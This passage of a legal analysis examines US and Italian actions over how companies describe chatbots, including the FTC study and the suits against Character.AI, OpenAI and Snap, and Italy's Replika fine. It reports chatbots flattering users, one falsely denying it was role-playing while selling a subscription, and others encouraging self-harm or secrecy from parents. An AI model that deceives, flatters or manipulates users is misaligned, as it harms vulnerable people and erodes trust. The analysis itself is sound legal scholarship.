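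Flattery is a hard case for the theory. OpenAI deliberately used customers' ratings to train its sycophantic GPT-4o update, but it didn't intend to make the model flatter people. If the FTC counts only distortions that a developer intended, the theory doesn't cover the update, even though it made the model less truthful for a very large number of people. If the FTC treats seeking users' approval as an undisclosed objective in itself, almost every chatbot would be deceptive until its maker explained how it was trained, because training on human ratings is standard practice.

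### Is publishing the document enough?

A developer that has published its behaviour document can at least say it isn't steering anyone in secret. Sayyed wants the FTC to go further and confirm that safety training and refusals are lawful if they match a company's disclosed policies.

Under the draft, companies must do more than publish a notice in fine print. The notice must become more "persistent and prominent" the further the design departs from what users expect. Steptoe finds little guidance on what would satisfy this in practice. By that standard, a behaviour document of many thousands of words, on a web page that most customers never open, looks rather like terms of service.

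The more surprising a developer's aim for its model is, the more prominently the developer should disclose it. Users already expect a chatbot to be polite and to refuse to help build a bomb, so a published document is enough for aims like these. But if a developer trained its model to leave out certain facts about a disputed massacre, a student who asked what happened would get a confident, incomplete answer, and a sentence in the document wouldn't correct her impression. The notice would need to appear next to the answer.

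Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation suggest that a law could require companies to publish their system prompts. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency of this kind. Companies would not have to write anything new, because the prompts already exist. Publishing them would reveal the crudest steering, but developers put much of a model's character into it through training, so a model with a strong slant could have a completely innocent system prompt.

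### "Truth-seeking", "unbiased" and "honest"

The FTC doesn't need its new theory when a company makes an express claim. "Truth-seeking" describes an aim, which implies some effort to pursue it, though Sayyed counts the phrase as puffery and a judge might agree if it stood alone. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line and said an employee had added it without approval. If the company had adopted that instruction as policy while advertising "truth-seeking" and "unfiltered answers", the FTC would have had a better case than in any of its proposal's hypotheticals. "Unfiltered" would have been easier to challenge than "truth-seeking", because an instruction to ignore a class of sources is a filter. By xAI's account, the incident looks more like Eli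 Lilly's stray email, and the case would depend on whether the company supervised its staff properly.

"Unbiased" is the riskiest of these words because it is absolute. In the IntelliVision case, the FTC could ask for error rates by race and gender. Political bias has no agreed measure, although a tester can ask the same question about politicians from two parties and compare the answers. Consistent differences in tone or refusals would be evidence against the claim, but identical treatment wouldn't prove the chatbot is unbiased, because one of the politicians may have done something worse. It would be much safer for a company to advertise that its chatbot refuses questions about both parties equally often, because it could have good evidence for that.

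An honest friend can be mistaken, so a chatbot's error rate is better evidence on whether it is "accurate" than on whether it is "honest". Stronger evidence against "honest" would be a model that writes in its reasoning that Dana's liver results are alarming and then tells her they are fine. A company therefore runs a greater legal risk from a tactful chatbot if it has promised honesty than if it has promised only help. Larkspur's makers would be unwise to add "honest" to a slogan that already contains "never judges", because if Dana asked whether her drinking had hurt her family, a truthful answer might well feel like a judgement.

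## American investigations and lawsuits over descriptions of chatbots

Since January 2025, advocacy groups and state attorneys general have accused several companies of describing their chatbots in ways that didn't match how the chatbots behaved. No court appears to have ruled on a motion to dismiss any of the states' deception suits against Character Technologies or OpenAI, so the states' accounts of what the chatbots did are still allegations.

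### Replika and Snapchat's My AI

In January 2025, three advocacy groups (the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project) asked the FTC to investigate Luka, which makes Replika. They alleged that Luka attracted vulnerable users by misrepresenting scientific studies, making health claims it couldn't support and publishing testimonials from people who didn't exist. They also alleged that the app's design encouraged those users to become emotionally dependent on it.

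The groups' request makes a stronger case against Luka's claims about Replika's results than against its claims about Replika's character. An invented testimonial is deceptive regardless of how Replika behaves, and a health claim is unlawful if Luka had no adequate evidence for it. Users' dependence on Replika is weaker evidence against a slogan such as "The AI companion who cares", because people also depend on friends who care about them. Replies that pressure users to stay, like some of the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues later recorded, would contradict the slogan more directly. Anyone can send the FTC a request like this, and the agency doesn't have to act on it. It doesn't appear to have announced any action against Luka.

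Utah sued Snap, the owner of Snapchat, in June 2025. Most of the suit concerned the app's design, but part concerned My AI, a chatbot that Snap had added to users' contact lists. The state alleged that Snap presented its app as safe for young people even though My AI had told testers posing as minors how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana and had advised one about a sexual encounter with an adult.

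Snap had some protection, because when it launched My AI in 2023 it warned that the chatbot was prone to making things up and could be tricked into saying almost anything. That warning helps much less against Utah's complaint than it would against one about wrong answers to homework questions, because a parent who reads that a chatbot can be tricked doesn't expect it to give a child such advice when nobody has tricked it. Snap could also argue that its general statements about Snapchat's safety weren't about My AI. But the company had put the chatbot at the top of the list of chats, so a parent who heard that Snapchat was safe had little reason to think My AI was an exception.

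### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its two founders in a complaint dated 8 January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), the state alleges that the company marketed its platform as safe for young people, but that minors encountered sexual content, manipulation and material about self-harm there. Some characters allegedly called themselves psychologists or doctors and gave minors mental health advice. The state also accuses the company of collecting children's data without parental consent.

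Kentucky says that some of the chatbots imitated characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. The law judges a claim by how its target audience would understand it, and a company whose platform offers characters from children's shows will struggle to argue that it was addressing only adults. Character.AI could respond that users created those characters, but Kentucky also cites a demand from Disney that the company remove Disney's characters, which suggests that the company knew what was on its platform.

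More of the evidence became public in October 2026, when an unredacted version of the complaint appeared. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the complaint describes conversations from 2025, some allegedly with children, including one in which a chatbot called a user a "whale" and told them to starve. If these transcripts are genuine, they are better evidence than researchers' tests, because nobody can say that a tester provoked the replies.

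Character.AI has since added safety measures, and Oberoi couldn't reproduce the behaviour. This is weak evidence of what the chatbots wrote in 2025, but it could affect whether the state still needs an injunction. The 40 attorneys general who filed a notice in the company's bankruptcy think protection is still necessary. The Illinois Attorney General says the restrictions on minors are voluntary and incomplete, and that a future buyer could reverse them.

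In the same notice, the states say the company marketed Character.AI as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The case against Meta relied on the same contrast between what a company said publicly and what it knew privately. If Kentucky can prove what the company behind Character.AI knew, it will matter less whether "harmless" is a measurable term.

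Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, but federal law lets governments continue to enforce their regulatory statutes. Kentucky can still ask for an injunction and for penalties of $2,000 per wilful violation, although it would have to collect any money through the company's bankruptcy. Its claims against the founders could be worth more, because they haven't filed for bankruptcy.

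### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The third of the complaint's ten counts, for deception, is the most relevant to descriptions of a chatbot's character. The other counts include unfairness, negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance.

The Florida Attorney General's complaint begins with OpenAI's marketing, some of which is about safety. OpenAI calls safety "core to our mission", and the complaint quotes its assurance that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default".

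A larger share is about what ChatGPT can do. Besides the campaign about the farm, one advertisement showed a family tamale business using ChatGPT for coding, pricing, repairs and staff problems. Others showed people using it for recipes, car repairs and self-care plans. Social media posts promoted it for managing healthcare. OpenAI also wrote that its ChatGPT agent surpassed human performance "by a significant margin" on realistic data science tasks. According to the complaint, the advertisements never disclosed that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

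The deception count lists five ways OpenAI allegedly misled the public. Two concern ChatGPT's character, and one concerns its capabilities. Another is a process claim, which is a claim about what the company does, such as how it tests a model. The last is a failure to warn. The assessments in the table are inferences from the complaint and earlier cases.

| Alleged deception | Kind of claim | Main evidence against it | Assessment |
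|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is safe to use | Character | Dangerous replies to testers posing as teenagers; no age check on the free version | Strong for the statement about teenagers, weak for the company's mission |
| It goes through adequate safety testing | Process | One week of tests for GPT-4o, where months were allegedly necessary | Strongest facts, but no clear statement to consumers |
| It can carry out complex tasks | Capability | Invented court cases, wrong tax advice, errors about the news | Weak, except perhaps for health |
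| It has human characteristics | Character | ChatGPT is software that says "I" and imitates emotion | Weakest |
| OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers | Omission | The advertisements don't mention the risks | Depends on the safety claim |

Florida's strongest claim about ChatGPT's character concerns the statement about teenagers. The statement names an age group, and "by default" suggests that parents don't need to do anything. Florida alleges that the free version doesn't check users' ages, and that parents get alerts only in "limited situations", and only if the family has chosen to link its accounts. A court could check these allegations about the product's design without deciding how many bad replies are too many. The complaint also cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose researchers posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then supplied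 detailed plans for drug use, very low-calorie diets or self-injury.

OpenAI's lawyers will probably rely on the word "helps". They could argue that the company's safeguards help keep teenagers safe in the same way that seat belts help keep passengers safe, even though some passengers die in crashes. That reading is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with "by default" if the safeguards don't apply to a teenager who never gives an age. "Core to our mission" is much weaker evidence for Florida because it describes a priority, like Yahoo's statement that protecting data was "paramount".

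Another problem for Florida is that it will have to match each of OpenAI's statements with the version on sale at the time. Five of the users the state describes, including Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, had used GPT-4o. By June 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5.

### What Florida says about testing

Florida's most damaging allegations concern GPT-4o's release in 2024. The state alleges that OpenAI moved the launch to the day before a competing Google release, and replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation. It also alleges that Altman overruled safety staff who asked for more time. The complaint quotes an employee who said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, reportedly admitted later that the testing had been "squeezed".

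If these allegations are true, OpenAI can't blame the unpredictability of language models, because the company decided how long to test. But a deception case also needs a statement, and the Florida Attorney General's description of OpenAI's marketing doesn't include one about testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems, but few people will have read that document before opening ChatGPT. Florida could argue that "safe" implies adequate testing. That seems plausible, but the claim about testing would then depend on the claim about the chatbot's character.

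The complaint also describes a pledge that OpenAI would give 20% of its computing power to a team studying how to keep advanced AI under control. The team allegedly received 1% or 2%, mostly on old hardware. This looks more like a broken promise than anything in the advertisements does, because anyone with the company's records could compare the figures. Florida doesn't list the pledge as a deception, perhaps because it would be hard to show that it influenced anyone's decision to use ChatGPT.

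Much of this account comes from press interviews and former employees' public remarks. Florida could write a complaint from these sources, but it will need testimony or internal documents to prove its allegations.

### Capabilities, human characteristics and warnings

The capability claim is weak because ChatGPT can do one task well and still fail at another. An advertisement that shows it helping a farmer keep records can be true even if ChatGPT also invents a court case for a lawyer in Miami. Florida has a better argument that the advertisements are misleading because they show only successes. OpenAI will answer that ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes, and the court would have to decide whether that notice corrects the impression the advertisements gave.

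The statement about data science is specific enough to test, but Florida offers no evidence that it was wrong. The state has stronger evidence for challenging the company's promotion of its chatbot for managing healthcare. It cites a 2026 study in which people who used AI systems, including ChatGPT, reached a wrong diagnosis as often as people who tried to diagnose themselves. Two users described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

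Florida's theory that ChatGPT falsely claims human characteristics faces the same difficulties as any case based on a chatbot's use of "I". The complaint cites a Turing test, in which people talk to a human and a machine and then guess which is which. Participants took GPT-4.5 for the human more often than they chose the real one. But they didn't know in advance which was the machine, whereas people who open ChatGPT know they're talking to one. The Florida Attorney General seems to anticipate this objection, adding that these users may still believe the machine is aware. That is a more realistic account of how someone could be misled, but it would require evidence of what users believe.

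The complaint contains a much better example of a chatbot misdescribing itself. Allan Brooks, a Canadian who hadn't finished high school, spent weeks discussing a supposed mathematical discovery with ChatGPT. The discovery was nonsense, but when he asked whether ChatGPT was only playing a role, it replied, "No, I'm not role-playing". It also told him he would need a paid subscription to develop the theory, and he bought one. A false answer to a sincere question, in a conversation that also produced a sale, is close to an ordinary deceptive sales pitch. But Brooks isn't a Florida consumer, and the state uses his story to illustrate manipulation and doesn't list it as a deceptive statement.

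The failure to warn adds little to the other four. It will strengthen Florida's case if the state proves that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe and knew of the risks. Otherwise, it fits better under unfairness than deception.

### Evidence about other chatbots

Several of the complaint's most striking figures don't isolate ChatGPT:

- A finding that 45% of answers about world events contained errors comes from a study of several AI assistants.
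- The evidence that teenagers show signs of addiction comes from a Drexel University study of Reddit posts about companion chatbots.
- In a Florida Atlantic University survey, 13% of teenagers who used chatbots said they had been exposed to suicidal messages. The complaint describes the subject as chatbots "like ChatGPT".
- The figure that 90% of chatbots supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month comes from Clark's test of ten therapy and companion bots.
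- A chatbot told a researcher posing as a teenager who heard voices that a trip into the woods sounded like "a fun adventure". The complaint doesn't identify the chatbot.

This industry-wide evidence can show that OpenAI should have known about a risk, which matters for penalties. But chatbots differ too much from one another for it to show how ChatGPT behaved.

The evidence about ChatGPT itself also has gaps. The complaint cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Users had made those conversations public, so they may not be typical, and "yes" is often the right answer. Florida also cites the trial by Fang and colleagues, in which heavier use went with loneliness, but the trial didn't show that the use caused the loneliness. The accounts of users' deaths largely come from news reports and other plaintiffs' complaints,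 which aren't findings either.

Florida could still win. A complaint only has to set out a case that could succeed, and the state can later ask OpenAI for transcripts, test results and marketing data. At trial, a sample of ChatGPT's replies to Florida teenagers would be stronger evidence than all five general studies.

### The eight suits of 14 October 2026

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman in October, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

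The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims, especially to parents, that a harmful product was safe. They also allege that it falsely called ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable". They contrast these descriptions with replies that assisted with violence or suicide, gave dangerous medical advice or encouraged delusions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, also contrasts publicly marketing ChatGPT as safe with speeding up its safety testing.

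The states emphasise different conduct. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that Iowa accuses ChatGPT of acting agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. Arizona says the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, the authorities or friends. If true, that would be powerful evidence against any promise of safety OpenAI made to parents, because the product would have been undermining those same parents. Iowa also has a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and Montana adds claims under its privacy law.

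The states say that OpenAI created a false appearance of safety through its nonprofit status, its pledge of computing power and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. The age ratings are the most promising basis for a deception claim. Parents use them to decide what a child may download, and they are more specific than a general assurance because they give an age. A court could also check the claimed ratings against the criteria for them. Parents can infer much less from OpenAI's nonprofit status about how a chatbot will treat a 13-year-old.

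Bernard and Hendrix also describe the states' argument that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated emotion to keep people talking. This argument makes it harder for OpenAI to treat warmth as evidence of safety. A chatbot that agrees with a distressed teenager may seem supportive in a short demonstration but do harm over several months.

OpenAI responded that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve them. Levy reports several more specific points from the company:

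- ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and users under 18 need a parent's or guardian's permission.
- The version for teenagers has safeguards designed to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content.
- Nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity.
- Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average.

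The last two figures are relevant to how useful ChatGPT is, but they aren't evidence against the claim that it harms a minority of users. If 95% of teenage users spend ten minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other 5% spend 90 minutes, the average is 14 minutes, even though one user in 20 spends more than ten hours a week on it. The states' worst examples involve heavy users like these.

OpenAI's description of its safeguards is more careful than its marketing. "Designed to reduce exposure" states an aim, which occasional failures don't contradict. "Helps keep teens safe by default" goes further by describing a result that parents can expect. If OpenAI had used only the first phrase, the states would have needed much more evidence about how it designed and tested its safeguards.

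Because each state sued under its own law, the courts could reach different results on the same passages, as they did with Uber's slogans. Florida's complaint disclaims any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court. Separate suits are expensive to defend, and OpenAI may settle them before any judge decides what "safe" means. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, has said the company wants to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

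### California's suit over assurances about testing

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its assurances about how it monitored and tested experimental models. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI told users and the public that its safeguards included robust monitoring and research environments secure enough to contain the models. The Attorney General also alleges that these statements were misleading because OpenAI didn't follow its internal policies and continued its experiments despite evidence that the safeguards were insufficient.

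California's process claim is better constructed than Florida's claim about testing because it identifies both the assurances and the practice that allegedly contradicted them. California doesn't need to define "safe" or estimate how often ChatGPT gives bad replies, because it can compare what OpenAI said it did with what it did. It can use OpenAI's internal policies as the standard. In this respect the case resembles the FTC's complaint against Eli Lilly.

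Materiality is harder to establish. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals may not care how OpenAI contains its experiments, but a business that gives OpenAI's agents access to its computer systems has much more reason to. The complaint alleges that the assurances misled customers as well as the public. Unlike a private plaintiff, California's attorney general can sue over a misleading business practice without identifying a customer who relied on it and lost money.

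OpenAI controls the records the state needs to prove its case. The California Attorney General complains that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If a judge orders OpenAI to produce more, internal documents could show whether staff believed the company's assurances when it made them.

### Penalties and other remedies

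Florida can ask for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Under the state's statute, a violation is wilful if the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so Florida doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended to mislead people. Kentucky is asking for $2,000 per wilful violation, and California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation.

The total penalty depends mostly on what a court counts as a violation. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted 20,000 children as one violation each, the maximum would be $200 million in Florida and $40 million at Kentucky's rate. If it counted 20 deceptive advertisements instead, the Florida maximum would be $200,000. Juries can count violations in the tens of thousands, as the New Mexico jury that ruled against Meta did when it counted 75,000.

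The Florida Attorney General also wants restitution, the company's profits from the alleged violations, and damages, including treble and punitive damages. An injunction would forbid OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn about them. It would also require the company to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting data from children under 13.

Florida went further in September 2026, when it asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails set by third parties, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. No ruling on that request appears to have been published. Both measures would do much more than correct a false statement. A judge who found only that a post about teenagers was misleading would normally order OpenAI only to stop making that claim.

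### Why states plead unfairness as well

If Larkspur's makers lost a deception case, they could delete "who never judges" from the store listing and leave the app unchanged. The listing would be more accurate, but Dana would still get the same cruel replies. An unfairness claim challenges the practice itself, so it gives a court a better reason to order changes to the product.

Florida's first count lists ten unfair practices. Seven of them, including the lack of age checks, features that encourage compulsive use and inadequate safety testing, don't require a false representation. These parts of the case would survive even if a court decided that all of OpenAI's safety statements were puffery. They would also cover a child who heard about ChatGPT from a friend and whose parents had never seen an advertisement for it.

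State law can make unfairness easier to prove than it is for the FTC. The Florida Attorney General cites an older definition that covers practices that offend public policy and are "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". The complaint also argues that OpenAI's conduct meets the stricter test of substantial injury that binds the FTC, which protects the state's claim if a judge prefers that test. A separate count alleges unconscionable conduct, based partly on terms of use that people must accept in full to use the product.

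The stricter test requires weighing the benefits, which will be difficult. Florida alleges that the dangers outweigh "any benefits of ChatGPT use", so a court would have to weigh a small number of terrible outcomes against everything that millions of people get from the product. Florida would do better to weigh one practice at a time. Leaving out an age check saves OpenAI some money and adults some trouble, and neither benefit is large compared with the harm of giving a child instructions for self-injury. But age checks also have drawbacks, such as making adults hand over identity documents, so even this comparison isn't one-sided.

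The two theories also support each other. A state can use the company's assurances that the product was safe to show that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid an injury, because a parent who believed the assurances had no reason to supervise the conversations. The injuries, in turn, help show that the false assurances concerned something important.

A deception claim has one clear advantage over an unfairness claim, because a state may ban misleading commercial speech. An unfairness order that told OpenAI what ChatGPT may say would regulate output that the First Amendment may protect. An order to check users' ages or test a model before release would raise fewer constitutional problems than a ban on particular replies. A state that pleads both theories can continue its case if the First Amendment argument defeats one of them.

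### The FTC's study and investigation

The FTC began with a study of companion chatbots, ordering Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI on 11 September 2025 to provide information about theirs. Among other things, it asked how the companies tested for harm to children, how they made money from users' engagement, how they developed and approved characters, and what they told users and parents in advertisements and notices about the risks. The answers about advertisements and notices would let the agency compare a company's descriptions with its tests.

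Meador (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, stressed that the FTC wasn't conducting the study for "a specific law enforcement purpose". But he called chatbots "products like any other", and said the agency shouldn't hesitate to act if later inquiries showed that a company had broken the law. He also quoted a White House plan that describes the inner workings of advanced AI as poorly understood and its behaviour as hard to predict. A seller who can't predict what a chatbot will do has a weak basis for calling it safe, so this unpredictability is a better reason to avoid promising good replies than an excuse for bad ones.

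An investigation into possible violations followed in the summer of 2026. News of it emerged on 30 September, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026). On 14 October, the day of the eight state suits, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands (legally enforceable requests for evidence). A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the demands concerned potential consumer protection violations but declined to say more (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

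*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) attributes the details to a person familiar with the investigation. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The FTC also plans to question other AI organisations and compel senior executives to testify about their products. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case, because it could investigate unfairness with incident records alone. But an investigation isn't an accusation, and this one seems to concern security more than how a chatbot treats lonely or distressed people.

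The FTC doesn't appear to have charged any company over a companion chatbot's character. It came closest in January 2025, when it announced that it had referred a complaint about My AI to the Justice Department over alleged risks and harms to young users. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and chairman a few days later, objected that the complaint misapplied Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. The department doesn't appear to have filed it. Ferguson's objection doesn't rule out a case about a false slogan, which would concern a company's advertising rather than its chatbot's replies. But it suggests that under his leadership the FTC would rather bring deception claims than unfairness claims.

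## Italy's action against Replika

Two years before American advocacy groups complained to the FTC about Replika, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on how organisations may use personal information. In both decisions the Garante compared what Luka said about its product with what the product did, but it did not rule in either that Luka had deceived anyone about Replika's character.

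### The urgent order of February 2023

The case began with news reports about tests of Replika, which pointed to risks for minors and emotionally fragile people. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) is an urgent order that the authority's president signed alone, subject to the board's approval within 30 days. It relies on those reports and on some checks by the Garante. New users had to give a name, an email address and a gender, but not an age. Replika didn't block users even when they said outright that they were minors, and it sent replies that the Garante considered plainly unsuitable for children and vulnerable people. Reviewers in the two main app stores had also complained about sexually inappropriate content.

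Replika's stated age rules differed from one source to another. The app stores rated the app 17+. Luka's terms of service banned children under 13 and required anyone under 18 to have a parent's or guardian's permission. In its privacy policy, Luka said only that it didn't knowingly collect data from children under 13.

The Garante also considered how Luka described Replika, which users could set up as a friend, romantic partner or mentor. On its website and in the app stores, Luka said the chatbot could improve people's mood and emotional well-being, calm their anxiety and help them work towards goals such as managing stress and finding love. The Garante reasoned that features meant to act on a person's mood could increase the risks to fragile users. On that reasoning, the description counted against Luka even if it was accurate, whereas the main question in a deception case would have been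 whether Replika did what Luka said.

The Garante addressed these concerns mainly through the GDPR's rule that a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. There are six, including consent and the need to perform a contract. Minors in Italy can't make a contract for a service like Replika, so Luka couldn't rely on one to justify processing their messages. The Garante also found that the privacy policy breached Article 13 by leaving out essential information, particularly about children's data. It concluded that Luka was violating Articles 5, 6, 8, 9 and 25 as well.

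The order restricted only data processing, but a chatbot can't reply to a message without processing it, so Luka complied by blocking the app and its website in Italy. Adults lost access too, because the Garante cited the lack of age checks and extended the restriction to all users in the country. If a consumer authority had only banned a misleading slogan, Replika would have stayed online.

The evidence showed that Replika had no working age check, which anyone could confirm by opening an account. It was much weaker on how often the chatbot sent harmful replies. The Garante didn't say how many conversations the tests covered, and it acted before Luka had responded.

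On 22 June 2023, the Garante suspended the order on six conditions. Luka had to:

- show users in Italy an updated privacy policy before they registered
- ask for users' ages on every registration page
- stop minors whom it had turned away from immediately entering a different date of birth
- give users an easy way to exercise their data protection rights
- submit a plan for keeping under-18s out
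- submit a plan for letting users report inappropriate replies

None of the conditions required Luka to change how it described Replika. Only the last directly concerned what the chatbot wrote.

### Luka's defence

Luka made most of its arguments in letters during 2023. It said that Replika was only for adults, that 17+ was the highest rating Apple allowed, and that it had put adult content behind a paywall. It said its privacy policy had mentioned children under 13 only because American law required it. Luka also said that the mobile app had blocked under-18s before the order, which contradicts the Garante's finding that the sign-up process didn't ask for an age.

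The company also said that it had removed erotic roleplay for everyone in February 2023, then restored sexual conversations only for people who were already active users on February 1. For Italy, it proposed a free version and a paid version with romantic but not sexual content.

In February 2024 the Garante formally notified Luka of the alleged infringements. Luka didn't reply or ask for a hearing. The Garante considered the earlier letters, but it ruled on the final charges unopposed, so its decision is a weaker guide to whether those charges would succeed against a full defence.

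### The decision of April 2025

Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) assesses Replika as it was on 2 February 2023, the date of the urgent order. The Garante found three groups of infringements.

| GDPR articles | What they require | What the Garante found |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(a) and 6 | A legal basis for each use of personal data | Luka listed general grounds without linking them to particular uses, and gave none for developing its language model |
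| 5(1)(a), 12 and 13 | Clear information about how the company uses data | The privacy policy was only in English, left out storage periods and was misleading on two points |
| 5(1)(c), 24 and 25(1) | No more data than necessary, and safeguards built into the product | Luka had no age checks at registration or during use |

Luka had since corrected some of these faults, but the Garante's technical staff found that its new age checks were easy to avoid. A child who had registered with a false date of birth could change it to the real one and keep using the app. Luka had introduced a 24-hour wait for people who failed the age check, but they could get around it by using incognito mode and another email address, even an invented one. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to correct the privacy policy and the age checks, and 60 days to report what it had done.

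The published decision leaves out the passages about the fine, but Garante privacy's press release *AI* (2025) puts it at €5 million. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Luka Inc* ranks the fine 74th among 3,051 under the GDPR and notes that Luka could halve it by paying within 60 days.

The Garante's final decision did not establish infringements of Articles 8 or 9, which cover children's consent and sensitive data. The press release is therefore slightly too broad in saying that the Garante confirmed the infringements it had alleged in February 2023. The Garante dropped the charge about children's consent because it accepted that Luka didn't offer Replika to minors. It reasoned that a company doesn't need a legal basis for processing that it isn't supposed to carry out.

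Luka's claim that Replika was only for adults also counted against it on the age checks, because it meant that any data Luka collected from a child was more than the service needed. The Garante therefore judged Luka's conduct by the company's own account of its audience, which is close to how a deception case works. But the terms of service in force in February 2023 let teenagers use Replika with a parent's permission, so it is hard to see how it was only for adults. A consumer authority would have had good reason to question Luka's account, because parents could read those terms.

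### The appeal and the training inquiry

A note on both the decision and the press release indicates that a court challenge is pending. No ruling appears to have been published.

A judgment in another case suggests one way Luka could win. In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled a €15 million fine that the Garante had imposed on OpenAI over ChatGPT. The judge held that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company generally answers to the authority of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment for data processing that affects people in several countries. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such an establishment in February 2024, after the Garante had opened its proceedings but before it imposed the fine that November. The Garante had argued that it could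 still punish violations completed before the subsidiary gained that status, but the judge found no legal basis for this distinction. She didn't rule on whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

Luka had raised a similar objection in May 2023, when it told the Garante that it had an establishment in the Netherlands whose staff helped make decisions about data. The Garante rejected this because Luka hadn't named the Dutch company, given its address or supplied any documents. In its terms of service, Luka described itself as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, accordingly lists the matter as a "national case" in its summary *AI*.

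The OpenAI judgment therefore helps Luka only if Luka can prove in court what it didn't prove to the Garante. The Irish authority had formally recognized OpenAI, while Luka had offered a general description of some employees. If Luka won on this ground, the court might never consider Luka's age checks or privacy policy.

When it announced the fine, the Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained Replika's language model. It asked what types of data Luka had used, how Luka had assessed the risks, and whether it had anonymised or pseudonymised the data (removed names and other details that could identify people). Luka had already said that it developed the model using small excerpts from conversations, after deleting such details and shuffling the excerpts. It claimed a "legitimate interest" in doing so, another of the GDPR's six legal bases. The April decision did not decide whether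 that basis was valid.

No result of the inquiry appears to have been published. The press summary of Garante privacy's annual report, *Relazione sull’attività 2025* (2026), mentions work on "relational" AI but doesn't name Replika.

### Transparency and deception

The GDPR's transparency rules require a company to give people certain information, even if leaving it out would mislead no one. Luka broke them by publishing its privacy policy only in English and by not saying how long it kept data. In a deception case, an authority would have to show that these omissions left consumers with a false belief that was likely to affect their decisions. That would be difficult, since few people choose a companion app based on how long it stores data.

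The Garante did find two parts of the privacy policy misleading, but neither would make a strong deception case:

- **Transfers to the United States.** Luka wrote that people who used Replika consented to the transfer of their information to the US. It later told the Garante that no transfer took place in the GDPR's sense, and the Garante treated this as confirmation that the policy was misleading. But Luka stored the data on American servers. A subscriber who had understood the sentence to mean that her messages would end up in America would have been right.
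- **Automated decisions.** Luka included information about people's rights over important decisions made entirely by software, which could make users think it took such decisions about them. It said that it didn't. The false impression made Replika look worse than it was, so it is unlikely to have persuaded anyone to subscribe.

A company could also satisfy the transparency rules and still deceive its customers. If Luka had published a complete privacy policy in Italian, users would not have learned from it whether Replika was as kind as its listing suggested.

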